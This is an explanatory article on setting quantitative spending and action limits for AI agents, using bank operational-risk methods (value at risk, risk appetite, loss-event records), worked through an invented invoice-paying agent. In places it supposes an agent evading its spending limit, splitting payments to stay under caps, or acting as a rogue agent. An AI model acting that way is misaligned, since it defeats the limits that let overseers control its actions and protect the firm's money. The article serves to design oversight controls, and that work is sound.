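# Setting quantitative authority budgets for AI agents with operational risk methods

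## What an authority budget is and which banking ideas it uses

An authority budget is a set of numerical limits on what an AI agent may spend or do without further human approval. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as paying a bill, editing a customer record or sending a message. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots because a tool call can change something in the world. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adds that an agent observes, plans and acts in a loop over many steps, while human review is limited or comes later.

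Firms have long set limits of this kind for staff. A purchasing clerk may sign for one amount and a manager for ten times as much. Firms base these limits mostly on custom and on what they know about the people, and they have less of both to draw on for an agent. An agent also works faster than a clerk and can repeat one mistake hundreds of times before anyone looks, so its limit needs a better basis than custom. Banks estimate how often their processes fail and how much each failure costs to decide how much money to set aside for such losses. The same two estimates can in principle be used to set a spending limit for an agent, though the banks' experience also gives reasons to doubt the method.

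### The forms a budget takes

The simplest limit is a per-action cap, the largest single action an agent may take alone. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking transactions as they happen, gives the example of a procurement agent at an invented company, Acme, that may pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 per transaction. The agent also has a cumulative cap, a limit on the total it may commit over a stated period, which in this case is $25,000 a month. A related protocol, *Provable Authority* (2026), shows the agent paying a routine $3,800 invoice by itself. An invoice beyond its limits goes to a manager, and one above $25,000 also goes to a second approver. Their approval covers only that payment, so the same two limits apply to the next invoice.

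A per-action cap is weak on its own, since an agent that may pay $5,000 at a time can pay $100,000 in twenty payments. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, lists repetition, splitting and timing as ways that individually valid payments can together exceed the intended limit. Designers can leave this gap open by accident. Under *AIP* (2026), a protocol for one agent to delegate work to another, a budget value of 50 lets the second agent spend up to 50 cents on a task, but the check does not add up earlier spending, so the software that runs the agents has to track the total.

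The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a specification for purchases by agents, sets the two limits separately. In AP2's *Payment Mandate*, an "amount range" limits each payment and a "budget" limits the running total. A payment is allowed only if its amount is within the range and, when added to what the agent has already spent under the mandate, stays within the budget. Circle, which issues the dollar-pegged token USDC, sells agent wallets with limits over more periods. A customer who sets a global limit must set caps per transaction, per day, per week and per month, and none may exceed the next. A wallet with no custom limit can move up to 100 USDC a month.

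A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a short time. It does little to reduce the size of any one loss, but it gives people time to notice a problem. If an agent is limited to 30 payments an hour, it can make at most 30 bad ones between hourly checks. A limit can also count a particular action over a longer period. AP2 lets a user allow, for example, at most twelve monthly payments, and *Bounded Agents* (2026), a security design for chains of agents, sets a ceiling on irreversible effects. Count limits suit actions that have no obvious price, such as deleting records or writing to customers.

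An authority budget can prohibit an action outright by setting its permitted count to zero. For example, a firm might forbid its payment agent to change a supplier's bank details or to pay anyone outside an approved list. AP2 and Circle both support lists of permitted payees.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) pairs each class of action with a safe default, a less committing action that the system carries out when it refuses the original one. For example, the system drafts an over-limit refund for a person to sign, and it logs a proposed deletion instead of carrying it out.

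### Computing costs and access permissions

Developers often use the word "budget" for what an agent costs to run. *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, tracks tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), tool calls and US dollars, and stops a run once any limited amount reaches zero. Those dollars pay for the model and bear almost no relation to the money the agent moves, since an instruction to wire a million dollars takes no more tokens than one to wire ten. *Bounded Agents* therefore sets separate ceilings for computing cost, irreversible effects and "cumulative blast radius", the total reach of what the agent has done.

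An access permission determines whether the agent can use a tool. Hsu and colleagues record permissions as two explicit sets, one for the classes of action the agent may take and one for those it may not. A budget requires such a list. But permission to use the payment tool covers both a $50 payment and a $50,000 payment, and it is the same for the agent's first payment of the day and its thousandth. Chen makes this objection to permissions in general, arguing that the decision is binary and does not account for how much risk the agent has already used up.

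A limit can also depend too much on how much of the budget remains. Chen's scheme avoids this by fixing the monetary cap that separates small payments from large ones, however much of the overall budget is left. Otherwise, an agent at the start of a month could treat a very large payment as a small one because none of the month's allowance had been spent.

### Operational risk in numbers

Bank regulators set international standards through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. *Definitions and application*, a chapter of the committee's capital rules in force since January 2023, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems" or from external events. The definition includes legal risk, such as fines and settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. An agent paying the same invoice twice is an internal failure,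 while a fraudster tricking the agent with a forged invoice is an external event. Including fines matters for spending limits because a $1,500 payment to a forbidden recipient can lead to a penalty far above $1,500, and capping the payment does not limit the penalty.

A loss event is a single incident that costs the organisation money or does other defined harm. Frequency is the expected number of loss events in a period, or per action. Severity is the size of the loss from one event, and it is described by a probability distribution because it varies. Expected loss is frequency multiplied by average severity, so a process that fails four times a year at an average cost of $2,000 has an expected loss of $8,000 a year.

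Expected loss hides most of what a firm would want to know about bad years. Two further measures look there. The one-in-1,000-year loss is the annual loss that the firm has a 0.1% chance of exceeding in any given year; banks call it the 99.9% value at risk. The name misleads slightly, as nobody has a thousand years of records and the figure concerns next year only. Expected shortfall is the average annual loss across the worst 0.1% of years. In the notation that Nagaraj and Lee use, with VaR(u) for the value at risk at confidence level u, it is

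ES(99.9%) = (1 / 0.001) × the integral of VaR(u) from u = 0.999 to u = 1.

The market-risk standard published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, defines expected shortfall as the average of losses beyond the value at risk. The two definitions agree when losses can take any size, but can differ when only a few sizes are possible, as in the invented cases below.

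| Process | Expected annual loss | One-in-1,000-year loss | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent $2,000 errors a year on average | $8,000 | $22,000 | about $25,000 |
| One chance in 500 each year of losing $4 million | $8,000 | $4 million | $4 million |
| One chance in 2,000 each year of losing $16 million | $8,000 | $0 | $8 million |

In the first row, small errors arrive at random, and the chance of more than eleven in a year is just under 0.1%, so the one-in-1,000-year loss is eleven times $2,000. In the last row, the chance of any loss is 0.05%, which is below the 0.1% threshold, so the one-in-1,000-year loss is zero even though a $16 million loss is possible. Expected shortfall includes that loss because it averages over the worst 0.1% of years. Half of those years bring a $16 million loss and half bring none, so the average is $8 million.

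A firm that looked only at expected loss would treat these three processes as equal. The problem is worst where severity has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large losses dominate the total. A few thousand observed payments may include none of those losses, in which case their average loss would be far too low.

### Limits and capital

Banks hold capital because they cannot predict which years will bring large losses. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the reasoning for loans, which also applies to operational losses. Expected loss is a cost of doing business, which a bank covers through its prices and provisions. Capital absorbs losses above that level, called unexpected loss, so that the bank can still pay its creditors. More capital makes insolvency less likely, but holding enough for the worst imaginable year would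 tie up money that could earn a return elsewhere. The rules therefore fix a small probability of failure and require capital equal to the value at risk minus the expected loss. For the second process in the table, that difference is $3,992,000. Basel II gave banks the option of calculating operational-risk capital with their own models, called the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), until Basel III replaced it with a standard formula.

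A limit can prevent a loss or make it smaller, while capital only covers the loss afterward. Suppose an agent misreads a decimal point and turns a $1,500 invoice into a $150,000 payment. A $5,000 per-action cap would block the payment and hold a draft for a person to review. With capital and no cap, the payment would go out, and the firm would cover whatever it failed to recover. But the cap would not block seventy-five wrong payments of $1,500 each, and the firm would have to cover those from revenue or reserves unless a cumulative cap or a person stopped them. Limits also delay good payments and take up reviewers' time every day, whereas capital lets the work continue.

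Nagaraj and Lee take the distinction further and argue that there is no equivalent of capital for the harms agents cause. A dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever it arises. The controls on an agent are not interchangeable in this way, because hours of human review cannot replace the ability to reverse a transaction. The harms also lack a common unit, since no agreed rate converts an exposed customer record into dollars. Some harms cannot be repaired afterward, such as a data leak, which no reserve can undo.

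The argument is convincing for data leaks but goes too far for payments. Nagaraj and Lee count an irrevocable payment among the irreversible harms, and Hsu and colleagues also class the movement of funds as irreversible. But a payment that cannot be recovered is still a loss in dollars, and a firm with reserves can bear it. Bank methods therefore fit a payment agent better than they fit most other agents.

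Chen uses the language of capital. The scheme charges each risky action against a reserve that shrinks as the agent receives authority, and refuses the action when too little remains. Because the refusal comes before the action, the reserve works as a limit whether or not money backs it.

Banks use both instruments. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), its current guidance on managing these losses, lists clear approval authorities and close monitoring of risk limits among the traditional internal controls. An authority budget is a control of this kind, but its size comes from the loss estimates that would otherwise be used to set capital.

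### The invoice agent

All the calculations use the same invented example, an agent that pays a firm's supplier invoices. It pays 50,000 invoices a year over 250 working days, and the average invoice is $1,500. That makes 200 payments totaling $300,000 on an average working day, and $75 million a year. In the firm's pilot before release, people checked 2,000 of the agent's payments and found 3 wrong, or 0.15%.

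The firm will accept a one-in-1,000-year loss of $250,000 from this agent. Banks would treat this figure as part of the firm's risk appetite, which the Basel Committee defines as the level and types of risk an organisation is willing to take, decided in advance and within what it can bear.

As a rough estimate, the agent would make 75 wrong payments in a year if the pilot's error rate held. These would cost $112,500 if each were of average size and the firm recovered nothing, which is well within $250,000. But $250,000 covers only about 167 average invoices, less than a single day's payments. One forged change of bank details, or one faulty update that misdirected every payment from the morning onward, could use up the whole amount before the close of business, and the pilot provides very little information about either event.

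The firm also has to base its limits on this agent's own volume, errors and possible losses, not on someone else's example. Acme's limit of $25,000 a month would cover sixteen average invoices, which this agent pays in the first hour of each month. The remaining 49,000 or so invoices each year would go to human approvers.

The firm first sets the acceptable loss and lists the agent's actions, including those that no money limit can cover. It then estimates the frequency and severity of losses and uses these estimates to calculate caps. Next, it must test the result against the known failures of bank models, set a joint limit if several agents share a model, enforce the caps while the agent runs, and revise them as evidence comes in.

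## Deciding how much loss to accept

The firm in the example will accept a one-in-1,000-year loss of $250,000 from its invoice agent. Someone with the right to set that figure had to choose it. Banks have a procedure for this, set out in *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The FSB wrote the principles mainly for the largest banks.

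### From a board's statement to a working limit

The procedure starts with a bank's risk capacity, the most risk it could take with its present resources without breaching its capital and liquidity requirements or failing its customers and investors. The bank's risk appetite must stay within that capacity. Risk limits divide the appetite among business lines, legal entities and types of risk. Managers then compare the limits with the bank's risk profile, its actual exposure at a given moment.

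Suppose the firm in the example has a capacity of $10 million, the most it could lose in a year before breaking the terms of its bank loans. Its board accepts a one-in-1,000-year operational loss of $2 million, which leaves room for poor sales and for mistakes in the estimate. The board allots $500,000 of this to the accounts payable department, which allots half of its share to the agent. Adding up the shares assumes that every department has its worst year at once, which is usually cautious. If the department later needs a larger share, it can take over another department's unused share without raising the total.

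Below the business line, limits apply to individual people. A bank's board delegates lending authority to the chief executive, who delegates smaller amounts to managers, who delegate still smaller amounts to loan officers. Nobody can delegate more authority than they have. A loan above an officer's limit needs approval from someone with a higher limit, and banks commonly count what the borrower already owes toward the limit, so that an officer cannot split a large loan into smaller ones to stay under it. An agent belongs at the bottom of this chain. If the accounts payable manager can approve payments of up to $25,000, the agent's per-action cap should be $25,000 at most.

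A firm's risk appetite limits how much it may lose, which is separate from the limit that delegated authority sets on how much a person may commit. The invoice agent commits $75 million a year in payments under a loss appetite of $250,000, about 0.33% of that amount.

Managers also need a warning before losses reach the limit. The Financial Stability Board expects them to act on exposures that are close to a limit as well as on those above it, and many banks define "close" with an early-warning level. On the earlier estimate, the invoice agent's errors cost $112,500 in an average year. If errors happen independently and nothing unusual is wrong, a warning set at $125,000, half the appetite, would go off in about one year in six, and one set at $150,000 in about one year in 300. Comparing each month's losses with the expected $9,400 would give earlier notice than either.

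When a bank breaches a limit, the business line reports it to the chief risk officer and senior management. The chief risk officer promptly tells the chief executive and the board if the breach could take the bank past its overall risk appetite. This only works if people act on breaches. JPMorgan's managers repeatedly failed to do so in 2012, before large trading losses.

### Why operational losses fit the procedure badly

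Banks have found it particularly hard to state how much operational risk they will accept. For the Basel Committee's *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2014), 60 systemically important banks in 20 jurisdictions rated their own compliance with eleven principles. One of the four principles they had implemented least thoroughly requires the board to approve a statement of the nature, types and levels of operational risk that the bank will assume. Many banks told the committee that such a statement was harder to write than one for credit or market risk. Banks that had one often used operational losses as a percentage of gross revenue, which measures past losses. Nobody checked the banks' ratings on site, so actual compliance may have been worse.

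Progress in developing and using risk appetite frameworks in general was also uneven, according to *FSB peer review report on risk governance* (2013), Corporate Law and Governance's summary of a Financial Stability Board review. PwC's *Risk Appetite Framework* (2017), which draws on a 2014 industry survey, describes banks' practices as "markedly divergent". Among other difficulties, banks reported trouble making the framework work below the level of the whole enterprise, where an agent's limit has to apply.

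These surveys are old, and banks may have improved since. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021) made technical changes to the guidance, such as fitting the principles to Basel III and updating the advice on technology. It did not remove the underlying difficulty that banks earn no return for taking operational risk.

A bank that lends to weaker borrowers suffers more defaults but charges more interest, so its board can compare the extra interest with the extra losses. A trading desk can make the same comparison for a larger position, and can usually sell if the risk isn't worth taking. But a wrong payment brings in no income to weigh against the loss. The only way to guarantee no wrong payments is to stop paying invoices, so the answer any board would give, that it wants none, doesn't help the person setting limits. Exposure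 to errors is also harder to see than exposure to loans, because a bank can look up how much it has lent, but errors can arise in every process it runs.

Deciding how much loss to accept is a little easier with an agent, because its independence brings a return by saving people's time. If people checked every invoice and caught every error, they would prevent an expected loss of $112,500 a year, or $2.25 per invoice. Judged by expected loss alone, checking every invoice is not worthwhile if each check costs more than $2.25. The firm therefore weighs errors against the cost of review, much as a lender weighs defaults against interest. This calculation leaves out rare large losses, which could justify more checking, and it cannot be done for harms without a price.

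### Where regulators and banks stand on agents

American guidance on model risk does not help with deciding how much loss to accept. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with a text usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 26-2. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced it to the banks it supervises. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and said they would soon ask for information on how banks use them. They also said that banks would face no supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance, so it would not have been binding even if it had covered agents.

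Banks still have to control their agents. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* quotes a passage of SR 26-2 in which the agencies expect a bank's own risk management to determine the controls on tools that the guidance does not cover. The guidance excludes the agents themselves, but a statistical loss model that a bank used to set an agent's limit would probably meet the agencies' definition of a model, which is a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates.

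Hsu and colleagues argue that the exclusion worsened an existing problem, because regulators already lacked a shared vocabulary for comparing agents across banks. Each firm defines its agents' limits in its own way, and no published standard specifies how to state those limits in a form that outsiders can test. Hsu knows the supervisors' side as a former acting head of the OCC, though the paper also proposes such a standard.

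The OCC returned to the subject in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it does not require banks to define a separate appetite for it. An agent's losses count toward operational, compliance or credit risk, whichever applies. Controls can become stricter as the possible consequences grow, so a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

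This suits a payment agent well, since a duplicate payment costs the same whether a clerk or an agent makes it. The weakness is that the OCC also says banks need not add up their AI risk. A bank that never adds it up could miss that twenty departments depend on the same model.

About 79% of American banks also answer to state supervisors, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September, the state agencies' umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use. A consultancy's review, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), describes international approaches as increasingly divergent, so a bank that works in several countries cannot assume that the American position holds elsewhere.

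Several large banks have set a limit of zero for agents that customers bring from outside. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, describes the restrictions as they stood in October. Citigroup does not let such agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its platforms, though customers can still share read-only data with some providers. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits until it establishes who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside agents until it builds its own protective tools. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, adds Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley to the list and reports that the banks have trouble telling what a customer authorised from what a rogue agent did.

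These reasons concern liability and identity, and do not include an estimate of how often agents cause losses or how large those losses are. A bank that cannot tell authorised agents from rogue ones cannot work out an error rate for either, so zero can still be a sensible limit. But the banks also profit from keeping agents out. Agents could move customers' idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, while the average American checking account pays 0.1%. Albu reports that it would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year to pay 3% on their non-interest-bearing deposits.

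Hsu and colleagues report that JPMorgan, Citigroup and Wells Fargo also run internal platforms on which their own teams build agents. The restrictions apply to agents whose design and permissions the bank does not control, so they are weak evidence about how dangerous agents are in general. A firm deploying its own agent is in a different position.

### A year's total or a single incident

A firm that wants a loss limit above zero has to decide what the limit applies to, such as total losses in a year or the loss from each incident. An annual limit matches the firm's accounts and counts repeated losses, so five losses of $50,000 use up the invoice agent's $250,000 just as a single loss of $250,000 would. But an agent can use up the annual limit in a morning, and the accounts may not show it for weeks. A per-incident limit is easier to connect to a per-action cap, but it doesn't limit the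 number of incidents.

Whether a loss exceeds the firm's limit also depends on what counts as one incident. If a faulty update misdirects a day's 200 payments, the firm could record one loss of $300,000 or 200 losses of $1,500. Counted separately, each loss would fall below a $20,000 limit, so the firm should group losses by cause.

The Financial Stability Board asks for measures of loss that a bank can add up and divide among its parts. This favours using the annual total as the main figure and the per-incident figure as a trigger for reporting. The firm in the example keeps its annual figure of $250,000 and requires a report to the chief financial officer on any single incident that loses more than $20,000.

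### One year in 20 or one year in 1,000

The confidence level determines which losses count. The table compares two versions of the invoice agent. One makes only ordinary errors, at the pilot's rate and under the same assumptions as before. The other also has a 1% chance each year (an invented figure) of misdirecting a full day's payments, with nothing recovered.

| Losses included | One-in-20-year loss | One-in-1,000-year loss |
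|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors only | about $135,000 | about $155,000 |
| Ordinary errors and the misdirected day | about $135,000 | about $430,000 |

If the agent makes only ordinary errors, the choice of level hardly matters. Adding the misdirected day nearly triples the one-in-1,000-year loss but doesn't change the one-in-20-year loss, because an event with a 1% chance is too rare to affect it. The agent would then meet a $250,000 limit at the one-in-20-year level but exceed it at the one-in-1,000-year level.

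The advantage of the lower level is that the firm can correct its estimate from experience. The firm has a 40% chance of exceeding a true one-in-20-year loss at least once in ten years, so a badly wrong estimate should show up eventually. For a one-in-1,000-year loss the chance is 1%, so ten years without a loss above the estimate are almost no evidence that it is right. Few firms will run the same agent for ten years, and Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent's risk changes when its model, tools or credentials change.

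The Financial Stability Board names no confidence level. The 99.9% level comes from capital rules meant to keep banks solvent, and losing $250,000 would not bankrupt a firm that can bear $10 million, so a limit exceeded one year in 20 would be strict enough. The argument for a stricter level is that a firm may run many agents. Fifty independent agents, each with a limit set at its one-in-20-year loss, would produce two or three breaches a year on average, compared with one every 20 years if the limits were set at the one-in-1,000-year loss.

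A firm with a single agent and ample reserves could reasonably choose the lower level. The firm in the example keeps the one-in-1,000-year loss because it expects to add agents and wants the figure to include the misdirected day. That figure depends largely on judgment about events the firm has never seen, so the firm should also state the one-in-20-year loss, which it can check.

### Before or after recoveries

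A gross loss is the full amount lost before any recovery, and a net loss is what remains after suppliers return money and insurers pay. The Financial Stability Board defines the risk profile in gross terms and, where appropriate, net terms. If suppliers returned 90% of what the invoice agent paid by mistake, its 75 errors a year would cause a gross loss of $112,500 and a net loss of $11,250.

Net loss is closer to the real cost, but it is a poor basis for a limit because recoveries arrive late and depend on who has the money. A regular supplier will usually return a duplicate payment, but a fraudster will not, so a good record of recoveries on small mistakes may not predict how much could be recovered after a large fraud.

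Recovering money from the company that supplied the AI is even less certain. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports a New York enforcement attorney's view that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. A firm cannot budget on this view, because it is an opinion about who ought to pay for consumers' purchases. The same panel noted that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, so the payment method also affects how much is recovered. The invoice firm therefore sets its limit on gross losses and reports net losses beside it.

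### Who signs

A bank's board develops the risk appetite statement with the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer, and then approves it. Some boards, however, only "receive" or "note" a statement that management has approved. The Financial Stability Board observes that boards that approve the statement themselves tend to understand the bank's risk appetite better, and it suggests that supervisors read the minutes for signs of rubber-stamping.

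A board cannot decide how much loss to accept from every agent. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform, according to Hsu and colleagues. The board can instead approve the total and the rules for dividing it. Each agent then needs sign-off from the manager whose budget will bear the loss and from someone in risk or finance who gains nothing from the agent's release. The team that built the agent should not sign alone, since it benefits from a generous limit while someone else pays for the errors. Banks separate these roles similarly. Business lines answer for the risks they take, and the chief risk officer approves the limits and monitors them independently.

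The signed statement should include the assumptions behind the figure. For the invoice agent, these are the number and average size of the invoices, the pilot's error rate, the model version, and the tools the agent can use. Daly quotes Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and auditing, who advises companies to reassess their controls whenever they update a model, connect a new tool, change a prompt or widen an agent's mandate. If the firm is running a different version of the agent from the one the accounts payable manager and the chief financial officer signed for, they have not yet accepted its losses.

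## Listing the agent's actions and separating those a money limit cannot cover

The same people sign off on an agent's losses and on the tools it can use. The invoice agent's most obvious tool sends payments, but an agent in an accounts department can often also edit supplier records, delete files and send email. A money cap cannot limit those actions because they have no amount. The firm therefore needs a complete list of what the agent can do before it estimates any losses.

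### Building the list

A good starting point is the matrix in the *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework* from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance. The framework recommends that firms document every interface and data source each type of agent can reach, give a business reason for each, and track changes. An authority budget needs three more entries for each tool: the largest loss it could cause, whether anyone can undo the action, and which outside people or companies the action binds.

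The largest possible loss depends on what the tool allows, which may be far more than the agent normally uses. If the invoice agent's bank login permits transfers of up to $2 million a day, the agent could lose that much in a day, although it usually pays out $300,000. Nagaraj and Lee compare unused permissions to undrawn credit lines, which bank rules count partly as loans because borrowers may draw on them later. An attacker who takes over an agent can likewise use permissions that its normal work never required.

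The firm should fill in the list from the agent's credentials, because a policy may specify read-only access while the credential also allows writing. Hsu and colleagues would record such a conflict and then test what the agent can actually do.

Some tools are hard to list. An agent with access to a command line can start any program, so one entry stands for hundreds. FINOS recommends blocking every program that the firm has not named, and warns that even this limits only what the agent can run, not what it can disclose. Firms with many old systems may be unable to produce a full list, and Hsu and colleagues think such firms' agents should receive close scrutiny. A budget needs an upper bound on losses, and a firm that doesn't know what an agent can reach doesn't have one, so it should cut back the agent's credentials until it does.

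Some frameworks turn such a list into a score. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, the systems it can reach and the reversibility of its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, so low scores on other dimensions cannot offset one serious danger. But full authority to execute transactions scores 3, so an agent that may spend $50 a month could be in the same tier as one that may spend $5 million. A firm can use the tier to decide how thoroughly to check an agent, but not to choose its spending limit.

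### Chen's seven classes of action

Chen sorts actions by asking a fixed series of questions, from the top of the table to the bottom, and the first "yes" decides the class. The answers come from the tool's technical specification, so the agent cannot get an action into a milder class by describing it differently.

| Class | Deciding question | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|---|
| External commitment | Does it bind an outside party? | Emailing a customer | Pass it to a person and pause |
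| High monetary | Does it move more money than the cap? | A large refund | Draft it for a person to approve |
| Low monetary | Does it move money within the cap? | A small store credit | The action itself |
| Destructive | Does it overwrite or remove data for good? | Deleting a database table | Log the proposed deletion |
| Modifying write | Does it overwrite or remove data that the system can restore? | Updating an address | Record the change without applying it |
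| Additive write | Does it only add data? | Saving an internal note | The action itself |
| Read only | Does it leave all data unchanged? | Viewing an order | The action itself |

The order matters when an action fits two classes. A wire transfer that also binds a vendor counts as an external commitment whatever its size, because Chen holds that undoing an obligation to a third party "cannot be priced at any budget". The contract also fixes each safe default in advance. Chen (2026) explains in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* that an operator could otherwise wait to see the charge for an action and then pick the default that minimized that charge.

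The classes fit the invoice agent less well than the table suggests, because it isn't clear whether paying a supplier is a monetary action or an external commitment. Chen's examples could support either reading, since a refund to a customer counts as monetary but an email to the same customer counts as an external commitment. A sensible rule is to treat paying an approved invoice as a monetary action, because it settles a debt the firm already owes and creates no new obligation. Ordering goods would be an external commitment.

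Actions in the three mildest classes also run without any charge against Chen's reserve. The system is meant to detect one large refund split into five small ones, but it would not charge the reserve for unrelated wrong payments below the cap, however many there were. The firm therefore still needs a cumulative cap.

A more serious weakness is that the questions cover only one action at a time. Changing a supplier's bank details is a modifying write, because the system can restore the old account number. Adding a new supplier to the approved list is an additive write, which the agent may do freely. But either change can send later payments to a fraudster, and restoring the record does not bring back the money. The firm should therefore class an action by the worst outcome it makes possible.

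### The operating boundary

Hsu and colleagues describe the whole deployment instead of single actions. Their operating boundary has four parts, which they write as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C),

where D is the deployment, T its autonomy tier, O the domain it works in, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited classes of action (together one part), and C the controls around it.

The autonomy tiers run from T0 to T4. A T0 system only reads and suggests. At T1, a person starts each action. At T2, the agent carries out a task of several steps, but a person approves every action that matters. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure. At T4, it acts without approval, while software blocks anything outside its limits. The tier depends on what people do, so Hsu and colleagues count a T2 agent as T3 if its reviewers approve everything by reflex. A firm therefore cannot claim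 the benefit of human review just because its software has an approval button.

Under one possible boundary, the invoice agent works at T4 on invoices from approved suppliers. It may read invoices, draft documents and make payments, but may not edit supplier records, delete anything or change permissions. Its controls include a per-action cap, a cumulative cap and a log of every tool call.

Hsu and colleagues divide actions into twelve classes, which fill some gaps in Chen's seven. They put changes to access rights and the creation of further agents in separate classes because these actions can widen what an agent can do. Chen's scheme would class a change of permissions that the system could reverse as a modifying write, like the correction of an address. However, Hsu and colleagues put all movements of funds in one class, whatever the amount, and list transaction caps only as one control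 in a catalogue of 55. A firm setting a budget needs their classes to describe what the agent can do and something like Chen's monetary split to limit how much it may pay.

An Agent Reliability Profile records the boundary, the supporting evidence, the minimum results the agent must achieve, and the changes that would void the profile. At Level 1, the firm compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running any tests. Level 2 adds the firm's own tests, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs them. Each part of the boundary has its own level, and the lowest is the headline level, so a well-tested spending cap cannot raise it if a claim about human review is untested. The paper's two worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts, have profiles that last at most a month. The proposal is still a working draft, and nobody has yet shown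 that a good profile predicts fewer losses.

### What to record as a loss event

Once the firm knows what the agent can do, it needs to record what goes wrong. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets) divides losses into seven types: internal fraud; external fraud; employment practices and workplace safety; clients, products and business practices; damage to physical assets; business disruption and system failures; and execution, delivery and process management. The invoice agent's duplicate payments belong under execution, and its payments on forged invoices belong under external fraud.

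The types fit agents imperfectly. Internal fraud covers acts meant to defraud the firm or get around its policies, and must involve at least one "internal party". The definition does not settle whether an agent that evades its spending limit is such a party or whether a process has failed. One faulty agent can also cause losses of several types, and a firm that sorts by type alone would miss the connection. ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* describes how the European Banking Authority (EBA) handles a similar problem with cyber risk by letting banks flag a common cause for events of any type. A firm can add its own flag for AI agents.

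Banks leave small losses out of their regulatory data, and Acadifi's *Operational risk loss data governance quality standards* gives the Basel minimum threshold as €20,000. Under that threshold, the invoice agent's 75 expected errors a year, worth $112,500 in total, could all go unrecorded. The firm should record every error from the first dollar, because software already logs every payment the agent makes. A high threshold made sense when a person had to write up each event. The firm's $20,000 threshold for telling the chief financial officer about an incident is separate and does not affect which losses are recorded.

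A firm should record each recovery separately from the loss. The Saudi central bank, SAMA, defines a recovery as a separate, later occurrence and gives the return of a misdirected transfer as an example. If a supplier returns a duplicate $1,500 payment after a week, the firm records both the loss and the later recovery. If it recorded neither because the money came back, the agent would look more accurate than it is.

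Near misses belong in the record too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites the OECD's term "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and notes that aviation and healthcare collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. If the reviewers in the invoice agent's pilot stopped the three wrong payments before they went out, near misses are the firm's only evidence about errors. The record should include the amount the firm would have lost in each one. But a blocked payment is not always a near miss. If an honest $30,000 invoice is blocked because it exceeds the cap, the firm learns about its cap but not about the agent's errors, so a person has to decide which blocked payments were wrong.

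### Tracing a loss to the deployed configuration

The Basel Committee asks banks for ten years of loss data, and the EBA's *Final Report on RTS Operational risk losses mandates* (2025) applies the same requirement to institutions whose business indicator, a measure of their volume of business, is above €750 million. Few firms will have ten years of loss data for an agent, and most of that data would describe systems they no longer run. The Committee considers loss data most relevant when it relates clearly to a bank's current activities, technology and risk procedures. To meet that criterion for an agent, a firm would need to record which configuration was running when each loss occurred.

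Hsu and colleagues identify a deployment by its model version, surrounding software and policies, tools, credentials, operating environment, accountable owner and the time. The model's name alone is not enough, because the same model can misdirect a payment if it has a bank login but not if it can only read test data.

Ezell and colleagues trace incidents to a chain of causes. Some come from how developers trained the model or the standing instructions they gave it. Others come from the scaffolding (the code that passes information between the model and its tools), the task, the tools or the information the agent received. In their example, a customer-service agent usually looks up a customer's past orders. When the order system's limit on requests blocks that lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead, and replacing the model would not fix the problem.

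Suppose the invoice agent pays a bill twice because the bank's system timed out and the scaffolding sent the payment again. A firm that recorded this as a model error might switch models and expect that to fix the problem. It might also assume that another department's agent, which uses the same model with different scaffolding, has the same error rate. To find the cause, investigators need the agent's activity logs, system documentation, and information about its tools. The AI provider may hold some of this, so the firm should arrange access before anything goes wrong.

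Every change of prompt or tool creates a new configuration with no loss history, so a firm that counted only exact matches would never have enough data. The firm should store the full configuration with each event and decide later which configurations are similar enough to combine.

### Harms that a reserve cannot repair

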